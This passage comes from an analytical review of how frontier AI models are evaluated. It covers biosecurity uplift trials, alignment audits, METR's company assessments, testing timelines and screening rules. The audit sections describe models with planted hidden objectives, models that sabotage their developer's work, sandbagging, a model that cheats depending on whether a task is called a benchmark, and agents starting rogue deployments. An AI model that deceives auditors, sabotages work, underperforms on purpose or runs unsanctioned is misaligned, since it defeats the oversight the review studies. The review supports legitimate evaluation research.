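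The trial gives much firmer evidence about how many novices could succeed at all. Four successes in 77 imply a true rate between 2% and about 13%, using the Wilson method for small samples. That is well below the 27% forecasters expected. So most novices would have failed in those eight weeks even with AI, whether or not it helped them.

Other measures from the trial suggest that AI did help a little. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes.

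*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, infers from the two trials that AI may help novices substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That is the most likely explanation, but the difference is less certain than the headline numbers suggest. Converting the digital trial's odds ratio to a ratio of success rates gives an interval that starts at about 2.4, slightly below the top of the laboratory trial's interval. The two trials also had different participants and tasks.

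The result is also out of date as a description of current risk. Nearly all the work was done with models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. A clear positive result would have carried over to later models, since they are generally more capable, but a null result does not. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Once they knew the outcome, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. Given these forecasters' record on the first trial, a new trial would be far more informative than their forecast.

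### When questions overstate the danger and when they understate it

A question test is likely to raise a false alarm when practical skill is the main obstacle. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the models often got technical details wrong on one of the harder tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. The AI group also thought less of the models' help in the eighth week than in the second.

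But the participants may have used the models badly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in the digital trial, where models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. A human trial therefore measures the participants' skill as well as the model's ability, and could fail to show what more practised users would achieve. In the task Hong and colleagues examined, however, people who used the models more didn't do better.

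Question tests can also miss a danger, especially when a model helps mainly by guiding a long project. Someone working for months may need help with planning, choosing the next step and recovering from failures, which a single question doesn't test. In the laboratory trial, AI seemed to help people get started and advance further, although it didn't raise the number who finished. With a longer deadline, more of them might have finished.

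A person working with a model can also outperform the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices in the digital trial scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. This is weak evidence, because a few participants found some of the questions online.

How much a model helps also depends on what information people already have. In one long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the most important scientific paper on the problem. Those without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it fits the idea that AI helps less once people have found the key information.

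The choice of participants matters for the same reason. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Neither a question test nor a trial with novices would measure that gain.

### A shorter trial on one fixed task

Most earlier human trials in this field were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025 with eight and ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Some of that work was needed only because the design was new. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) have since written 33 guidelines for human uplift trials, based on practice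 in medicine, economics and other fields. These could save later teams some of the effort.

Another way to save time is to shorten the task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

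METR had a practical reason to compare two models instead of giving one group no AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that a METR trial with software developers had become unreliable because a growing number refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, which probably made AI's benefit look too small. Lower pay may also have changed who signed up.

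The fixed task uses people's time efficiently because every participant produces a measurable improvement, large or small. In the main analysis of the laboratory trial, 144 of 153 people counted only as failures. The task also takes a day rather than eight weeks, so it fits much more easily into a release schedule.

The saving limits what the trial can show. Repeating it with more people would make the 1.8 more precise, but only for this task, and other tasks could give quite different results. The comparison also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If an earlier trial had measured the older model's uplift, evaluators could use the fixed task to estimate how much the new model adds, provided that the people and the work were similar. People speeding up a program can also quickly test whether a change worked. A short trial of this kind couldn't show whether a model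 helps with practical skills that take weeks to learn.

### Acting before a trial is finished

A trial lasting months would usually finish too late to inform the decision to release a model. The case for acting on a question test is that a developer can later relax an unnecessary safeguard, but nobody can undo an epidemic. By Kaur's reasoning about unequal stakes, even a small chance of danger can then justify a restriction.

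Anthropic acted on evidence of this intermediate kind in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials with novices showed notable uplift in bioweapons acquisition, and this contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4.

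Critics can reply that such restrictions may be unnecessary. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate ones from biologists and doctors. Opus 4 was among the models available in the laboratory trial, where AI users did no better on the main measure. This result doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the trial's interval includes a ratio of 2.53 and acquiring a weapon involves different work from the laboratory tasks. But the objection grows stronger as models improve. A low score was a good reason to clear a model when models knew less than experts. Leading models now outscore experts, so a rule based on the same questions would flag all of them, including any that give people little practical help.

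A reasonable compromise is to apply safeguards based on the question test and run a trial about every six months to check whether the safeguards are still justified. If the trial shows that they are too weak, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten them. Developers can't do this for an open-weight model after release, so the trial has to come before release to be of much use.

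## Audits with less time and less access

Auditors look for problems that nobody has specified, whereas a question test or a trial measures something that evaluators chose in advance. Auditors therefore can't know at the start how long they will need or which records will matter. A company can make an audit cheaper by setting an early deadline or by sharing less information, and sharing less also protects its trade secrets. Both changes mainly cause auditors to miss more problems, because they have too little time or access to find them.

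### What auditors can look at

Most outside testers work through an API, a connection that lets them send text to the model and receive its answers. Any further access depends on what the company agrees to share.

| Access | What auditors can check |
|---|---|
| Model outputs | How the model behaves in the situations they think to try |
| Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers | Whether it meant to do what it did, and whether it suspected a test |
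| Internal activity | Which ideas play a part in an answer, including some the model doesn't mention |
| Training data | Where a behaviour may have come from, and which related ones to look for |
| Ability to train the model | Whether it can do more than it showed |
| Company documents and data | How staff use the model, whether stronger ones exist, and whether public claims match private ones |
| Interviews | What the data mean, and what nobody has written down |

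A model's internal activity can show auditors where to look. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a study by Anthropic, describes an AI agent that examined a test model's internal activity and suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by questioning the model. An auditor who saw only the model's answers would have had to come across a conversation about drinks by chance.

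Some kinds of access are more useful together. For example, a model's visible reasoning is better evidence if the company hasn't trained the model to make it look good, and outsiders have to ask the company whether it has. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists AI companies' statements about this among the evidence for one of its assessments.

### Searching for a planted flaw

The best controlled evidence comes from *auditing games*, in which researchers give a model a flaw and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) gave four teams up to three days to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

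This suggests that access matters, but the evidence is a single failure. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the API.

Human auditors can't repeat a game to find out whether the fourth team failed for lack of access, because after the first round they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time. Anthropic's agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity, and it solved the same game in 13% of runs. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that searching the training data and examining the internal activity were key to winning. This supports the idea that the fourth team failed because it lacked access.

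#### Pooling many investigations

The agent often settled on an early theory and stuck to it. Anthropic's researchers therefore ran many agents in parallel and had an outer program combine their findings, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. An evaluator who runs only one automated investigation to save computing power could succeed less than a third as often.

Even so, 42% is lower than one might expect. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance of success, four would give a 43% chance that at least one succeeded, and ten would give a 75% chance. Either the investigations tended to fail in the same way, or the program didn't always recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The second problem would be just as serious in a real audit, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

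The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower. Planted flaws may not resemble those that arise in ordinary training, and the agents had some difficulties that human auditors typically don't, such as losing track during long investigations. The gain from pooling is therefore more useful as a guide to running automated audits than the 42% is as an estimate of how many flaws they would find.

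A second agent, built to provoke many kinds of bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted habits. But it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

#### Two hours of human review

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) later measured how much that reading adds in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. Three sabotaged the company's work without trying to hide it, and two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as a real audit. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

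The researcher got all five right and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur. On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but those cases hardly affected scores averaged over so many conversations, and its overall summaries left them out. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by spending two hours reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

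The agent's task was harder than usual because the two harmless models also behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But saboteurs that don't conceal anything are the easiest kind to catch, and three detections out of three are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 44% by the Wilson method.

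In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* found that auditors limited to lighter methods could not reliably tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming or lacked the ability.

### Ten days with an API, or eleven weeks with company data

METR's work in 2026 comes fairly close to comparing a short audit with a long one on the same company and the same question, though nobody has run that exact comparison. METR used a light protocol to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Besides the benchmark scores, it had Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic arranged with one member of staff. METR called the result a preliminary assessment.

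For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The review was not prompted by an upcoming model release. METR asked whether those agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

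The deepest of the three, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of that speedup is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

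| | Mythos 5.1 test | Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model before release | Agents in use inside four companies | Pace of research at one company |
| Time | 10 business days of API access | February 16 to March 16 | August 12 to October 29 |
| Access | The model with visible reasoning; benchmark scores; a questionnaire; one interview | The best internal models with their raw reasoning; private information on their abilities, use and monitoring | Internal training, computing and benchmark data; about 15 interviews |
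| Company's control over the text | Could review and edit it | Could redact private information or withdraw silently, but not block the report | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that even in the longest assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

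#### Doubts that the deeper access removed

Testing a model before its release gives no information about stronger models the company may already be using. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR could examine those models directly. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The second finding sets an upper limit on the danger, which METR could not confidently do for o1-preview in 2024. METR says it could limit the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects" because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access.

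The conclusion also drew on more kinds of evidence than a pre-release test usually has. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. Misbehaviour during real work is useful evidence because auditors don't have to invent the right scenario to find it, but outsiders must rely on the company to learn about most of it.

In the longer Anthropic assessment, data on unreleased models changed how the trend looked. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Internal models released to staff since then make that argument hard to maintain. By his account, they also raised the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores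 from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR could also test a competing explanation, that progress had sped up simply because Anthropic was increasing its training compute faster than before. Outsiders can only estimate how much compute Anthropic used for training, but METR had the figures. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled this explanation out.

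Interviews suggested causes for the speed-up but didn't settle them. Brinsa recounts that one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

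Much was still uncertain after eleven weeks. More access had helped METR narrow down the explanations for the acceleration much more than it had helped METR estimate its size. Most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

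#### Reading a company's case and checking it

METR has also reviewed parts of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. This finding was useful and required no access to training data. But a weak argument can have a correct conclusion, so readers still didn't know how large the risk was.

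When METR reviewed the August report, it had a private version and the data from its long assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The private version made a difference here. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the company's estimate, but a reader could easily have assumed a much lower number. Chan and Huamani report that METR judged the public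 version to have understated the acceleration overall.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier reviewed another section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the report can spot bad reasoning, but they have to take its facts largely on trust.

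In-depth assessments took time, though. METR published its doubts about the July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. The Frontier Risk Report came out about nine weeks after its assessment window closed. Neither publication could have informed a decision about the models it covered unless METR had shared its findings privately beforehand.

### Evidence that readers can't see

Auditors who see more confidential material may be able to publish a smaller share of their evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the light review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but removed nothing from it. In the eleven-week assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and some of the evidence, such as the benchmark estimates, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement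 "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is serious in this case, because if rapid progress is the danger under investigation, publishing a detailed account of how to achieve it could make the danger worse.

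*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written about six weeks before the assessment appeared, describes what is lost when evidence is redacted. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that public evidence lets companies copy one another's safety practices, lets scientists outside the industry help set standards, and lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many.

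One solution would be to let a second evaluator see the redacted material. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would not depend on a single team's interpretation. A second reading is more valuable here because METR and Anthropic both found much of the redacted evidence hard to interpret.

Any company in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. These choices would tend to make the companies look better, though METR stands by its conclusions.

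In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" so that evaluators could understand its systems as well as it does. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People familiar with the process said that testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its 2023 release, while some had less than a week for newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it still tested its models thoroughly,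 especially for catastrophic risks.

The claim about GPT-4 is testimony. Nobody tested the model once for a week and again for six months to compare what each test missed. The testers may have needed two months because they were working out what to look for, in which case a team with today's methods could find the same abilities in days. Or the abilities may have taken weeks to draw out, in which case a shorter test would still miss them. OpenAI's answer is convincing only for dangers that people already know how to test for automatically.

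The disclosed periods for outside testing before release have been short, but they have not steadily shrunk. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists periods disclosed by companies and testers, which the writer miclchen collected using an AI model and spot-checked. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, about three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. SecureBio had eight days with two versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. For many other models that outsiders tested before release, nobody disclosed how long the testers had, so the listed periods may not be typical.

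Testers may not spend every day of their access testing. The US government's testers had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Testers may also receive an early version that differs from the released one, so they can spend part of a short access period testing a model that no customer will use.

The UK's AISI had three working days to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research got its first version of the model on January 24, 2026, twelve days before release, and a second version two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Giving no assessment was more useful than finding no problems in a rushed test, because nobody could mistake it for evidence of safety.

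### A fixed minimum testing period

One remedy is to require that evaluators have a model for a minimum time before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that substantially novel systems often need at least that long. Among the periods listed for models released in 2025 and 2026, only METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before release, was that long. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

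A fixed minimum audit period would remove some of the competitive pressure to shorten audits. A developer that voluntarily allows four weeks may lose customers to a rival that allows one, but a rule that covers both would put neither at a disadvantage. Evaluators could also plan experiments that need several weeks, and would have less reason to limit themselves to those they can finish quickly.

The fixed four-week period may be too short for a model with new abilities and much too long for one that differs from its predecessor only in price. It might also discourage developers from fixing small flaws found late. If evaluators find a flaw in the third week and the developer retrains the model, either the four weeks start again or the public gets a version that nobody has tested for the full period.

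A longer testing period doesn't add evaluators, either. METR published its summaries on Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so four-week tests of the two models would have overlapped. To fit the work of its eleven-week assessment into four weeks, METR would have needed about seven full-time people. If the same few evaluators have to cover every developer, a longer period may just mean that models wait longer to be tested.

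A more fundamental objection is that the model may already be in use inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise staff can use the model to build its successor while customers and independent researchers still have the old one. The faster the company progresses, the further the public falls behind. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a four-week delay now leaves outsiders as far behind as an eight-week delay would have before late 2025.

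METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can lead to misuse or harm from misalignment, and that even a stored model is dangerous if somebody steals it. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms, but wants tests for dangerous abilities to begin earlier. A minimum period that started when staff first got broad access to a model would cover more of the risk, but it could delay companies' own research as well as their sales.

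Regular assessments of a whole company avoid that delay. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Evaluators can then spend months on difficult questions while short tests cover each new release. But a dangerous model that appears just after one assessment could go without a thorough examination until the next.

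A rule that sets a minimum period for audits should also specify what access evaluators get. Twenty days with an API would not have given METR the training figures it used to rule out faster growth in computing, and the team that failed in Marks and colleagues' game had as many days as the others. The rule could require developers to provide, from the first day, a stable version of the model, its visible reasoning and someone to answer questions. Only days on which evaluators had all three would count toward the minimum.

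## Screening first and reusing earlier results

Nobody has the staff to give every model and every update an eleven-week assessment, so developers must decide which ones get the full protocol. They can run a *screen*, a light protocol whose result determines whether the full one follows. They can also argue that a new model is so similar to one they have already assessed that the earlier verdict still holds. If either method leads them to skip the full protocol for a dangerous model, they miss the test that would probably have exposed the danger.

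### What a screen saves and what it misses

When a screen comes first, evaluators find a dangerous model only if the screen flags it and the full protocol then confirms the danger. Suppose the screen catches 80% of dangerous models, and the full protocol catches 95% of those it receives. Together they catch

$$0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$$

or 76%. Suppose also that the screen costs 5% as much as a full assessment and sends on 20% of all models. Every model incurs the small cost and a fifth of them incur the large one, so the average cost per model is

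$$0.05 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.25$$

or 25% of a full assessment.

If the full protocol would catch 95% of dangerous models on its own, screening first saves three quarters of the cost but raises the share of dangerous models missed from 5% to 24%. The screen accounts for 20 of those 24 percentage points, so even with a perfect full protocol, the two steps together would catch only 80%. An evaluator with money to spare should therefore usually improve the screen.

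Screening also reduces false alarms. With 1,000 models again, 100 of them dangerous, a full protocol with 90% specificity would raise 90 false alarms if evaluators ran it on every model. If the screen first narrows the group to 200 models, 80 dangerous and 120 harmless, the full protocol flags 76 of the dangerous ones and 12 of the harmless ones.

Of the 800 models that the screen clears, 20 (2.5%) are dangerous, about four times the rate among models cleared by the full protocol without a screen. Models that the screen flags and the full protocol then clears are slightly more likely to be dangerous than those the screen clears (4 in 112, or 3.6%), because 40% of flagged models are dangerous to begin with. A flagged model that passes the full protocol therefore warrants at least as much concern as a model that passed only the screen.

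#### Lowering the cut-off

Evaluators can catch more dangerous models by lowering the screen's cut-off, the score at which a model goes on to the full protocol. More harmless models will then go through the full protocol too. The table extends the example under the assumption that scores follow a bell curve of the same width for dangerous and harmless models, with the dangerous ones scoring about two standard deviations higher on average.

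| Dangerous models the screen catches | Share of all models it sends on | Average cost | Dangerous models the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 57% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% | 76% |
| 90% | 32% | 37% | 85.5% |
| 95% | 44% | 49% | 90% |
| 99% | 68% | 73% | 94% |

Among 1,000 models, moving from the first row to the second takes 100 more full assessments and finds 19 more dangerous models, or about five assessments for each one found. Moving from 95% to 99% takes about 244 more assessments and finds fewer than four more dangerous models, or about 64 assessments for each. Those assessments may still be worth doing if missing a dangerous model could lead to an epidemic. But a developer can make this choice only if it has measured how both dangerous and harmless models score on the screen.

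An average cost is also little help to a developer with a single model to release. The developer pays either 5% of the cost of a full assessment or 105%, and doesn't find out which until after the screen, perhaps shortly before the planned release date. If the score is just above the cut-off, the developer has a strong reason to explain it away, so it should set the cut-off before it sees any results.

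### What triggers a full assessment under current rules

Three leading developers have written their own rules for when to test more deeply: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe risks.

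| Rules | Lighter assessment | What triggers a fuller one | Evidence for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated "scalable evaluations" of every covered model | An internal advisory group asks for a "deep dive" | Scores compared with levels set in advance, plus judgement |
| Anthropic | Tests reported with each release | Three to six months have passed, or a model is significantly more capable or riskier | The company's own determination |
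| Google DeepMind | A check for material gains, typically after further training | First external release of a new frontier model, or a later gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | The model's origin, size and general benchmark scores; sometimes light tests of dangerous abilities |
| EU code | Light tests at points the developer chooses and justifies | Release, or a material change in the model, its use or the evidence | Light tests, monitoring after release and incident reports |

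OpenAI's scalable evaluations measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, and the company decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has it. A high score may lead to a deep dive, which might involve expert red-teaming or a laboratory study, or the advisory group can conclude at once that the model has crossed the threshold and needs safeguards. Skipping the deep dive saves time and money but risks a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company needs automated tests because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

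The system worked as intended for a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that an early assessment suggested the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two capability thresholds. OpenAI then ran more evaluations and concluded that it did. But one correct detection can't show how many dangerous models the first stage would miss, and Astra's abilities were hard to overlook. The rules may also change soon, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

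When Google DeepMind updates a model, it first asks whether the updated version has gained meaningful new abilities and, if so, whether the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. General benchmarks are a reasonable guide to broad progress, but extra training on virology could increase a dangerous ability without changing a model's scores in mathematics or coding. A light biology test might reveal this, but DeepMind's framework makes such tests optional at this stage.

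Google DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below the critical level, to catch models that might cross that level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, it may adjust the threshold. That makes sense if the threshold was too low, but it also lets a developer raise a limit that its own model has just reached. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

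Anthropic relies more on a schedule. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and some internal ones. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis of a newly released model only if that model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. For internal models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The timing rules don't define "significantly" by any score or margin.

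If the company wrongly considers a model unremarkable, a schedule still leads to another assessment within months, which is a clear advantage over a screen. However, customers may have been using the model for most of that time.

The EU code has the longest list of triggers. A developer must fully assess a model before putting it on the market. It must repeat the assessment if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a serious incident, or a better test method. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing it. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions.

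The code requires that evaluators get enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, but it sets no fixed minimum. The 20 business days mentioned in the previous section are only an example. A developer could defend a shorter period for a familiar test and might have to allow a longer one for a new method. The light tests between full assessments don't have to meet this requirement.

All four sets of rules leave the first decision to the developer, and none includes a measurement of how often its trigger would miss dangerous models. OpenAI comes closest to addressing this by aiming for tests with high recall (sensitivity) and planning periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. Those deep dives can reveal misses only if OpenAI also runs them on models that the automated tests cleared.

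### When an earlier verdict still applies

Reusing an earlier model's result takes less work than screening a new model and then assessing it in full, but it depends on the claim that the two models are alike in the ways that matter. Under OpenAI's framework, this is the default assumption for some models. If a model did not cross the High threshold, versions of it that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils (trains to imitate the original) ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly.

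The EU code sets out what a developer must show. It can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a particular risk, if

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger, though the developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk;
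- no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result. A model already on the market when the code appeared in 2025 can qualify without one if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less over time, because few new frontier models score as low as the models of that time.

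The clause is most useful for a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer releasing Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the strongest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little extra work to do for them.

A wrong claim of similarity can remove several checks at once. Under the code, the developer of a similarly safe model doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release, give independent researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its assessment. Those evaluators and researchers are the people most likely to discover that the claim was wrong. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough to serve as one, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the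 missing parts of the assessment.

### Small changes that matter

The strongest argument against reuse is that a small change can take a model across a capability threshold. Raising the token budget or adding a better scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, but AISI's hacking tests showed that a larger budget alone can greatly increase the success rate. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, removing refusals and adding web browsing accounted for most of the gain in biology. Browsing can also bring dangers that a test without it can't reveal. *Deep research* reports that, before releasing its deep research tool, OpenAI ran extra safety tests on the risks of browsing and trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages.

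Behaviour can change between model versions that look nearly the same. In peralice's small experiment, calling the task a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1, so an evaluator who relied on the earlier version's results would have missed the effect.

Some evidence also supports reusing earlier results. For GPT-5.4, assuming that misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model was at least as accurate overall as Williams and colleagues' replays of real conversations. But the replays were more accurate for most of the behaviours that had changed substantially, and an assessment of a new model is supposed to find those.

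#### Light benchmarks may be too imprecise

A small test that finds no significant difference between two models is weak evidence that they are equally capable. Suppose both score 40% on a benchmark with 50 items. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 19 percentage points in either direction. With 500 items it is still about six, though usually less if both models answer the same questions. A developer who wants to rule out a gain of three points will often need a test too large to be called "light". The EU code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify how wide.

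A developer needs more precision when the earlier model scored closer to the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the earlier model scored 10%, an undetected gain of six points doesn't change the verdict. If the earlier model scored 46%, the same gain puts the new model over the threshold. Before reusing a verdict, a developer should therefore consider both how similar the models are and how far the earlier score was from the threshold.

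#### Many small steps

Small gains can also add up. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 40%, the threshold is 50%, and the developer treats gains of up to three points as negligible. If the developer compares each update only with the previous version, four updates of three points each will take the model to 52% without triggering a new assessment.

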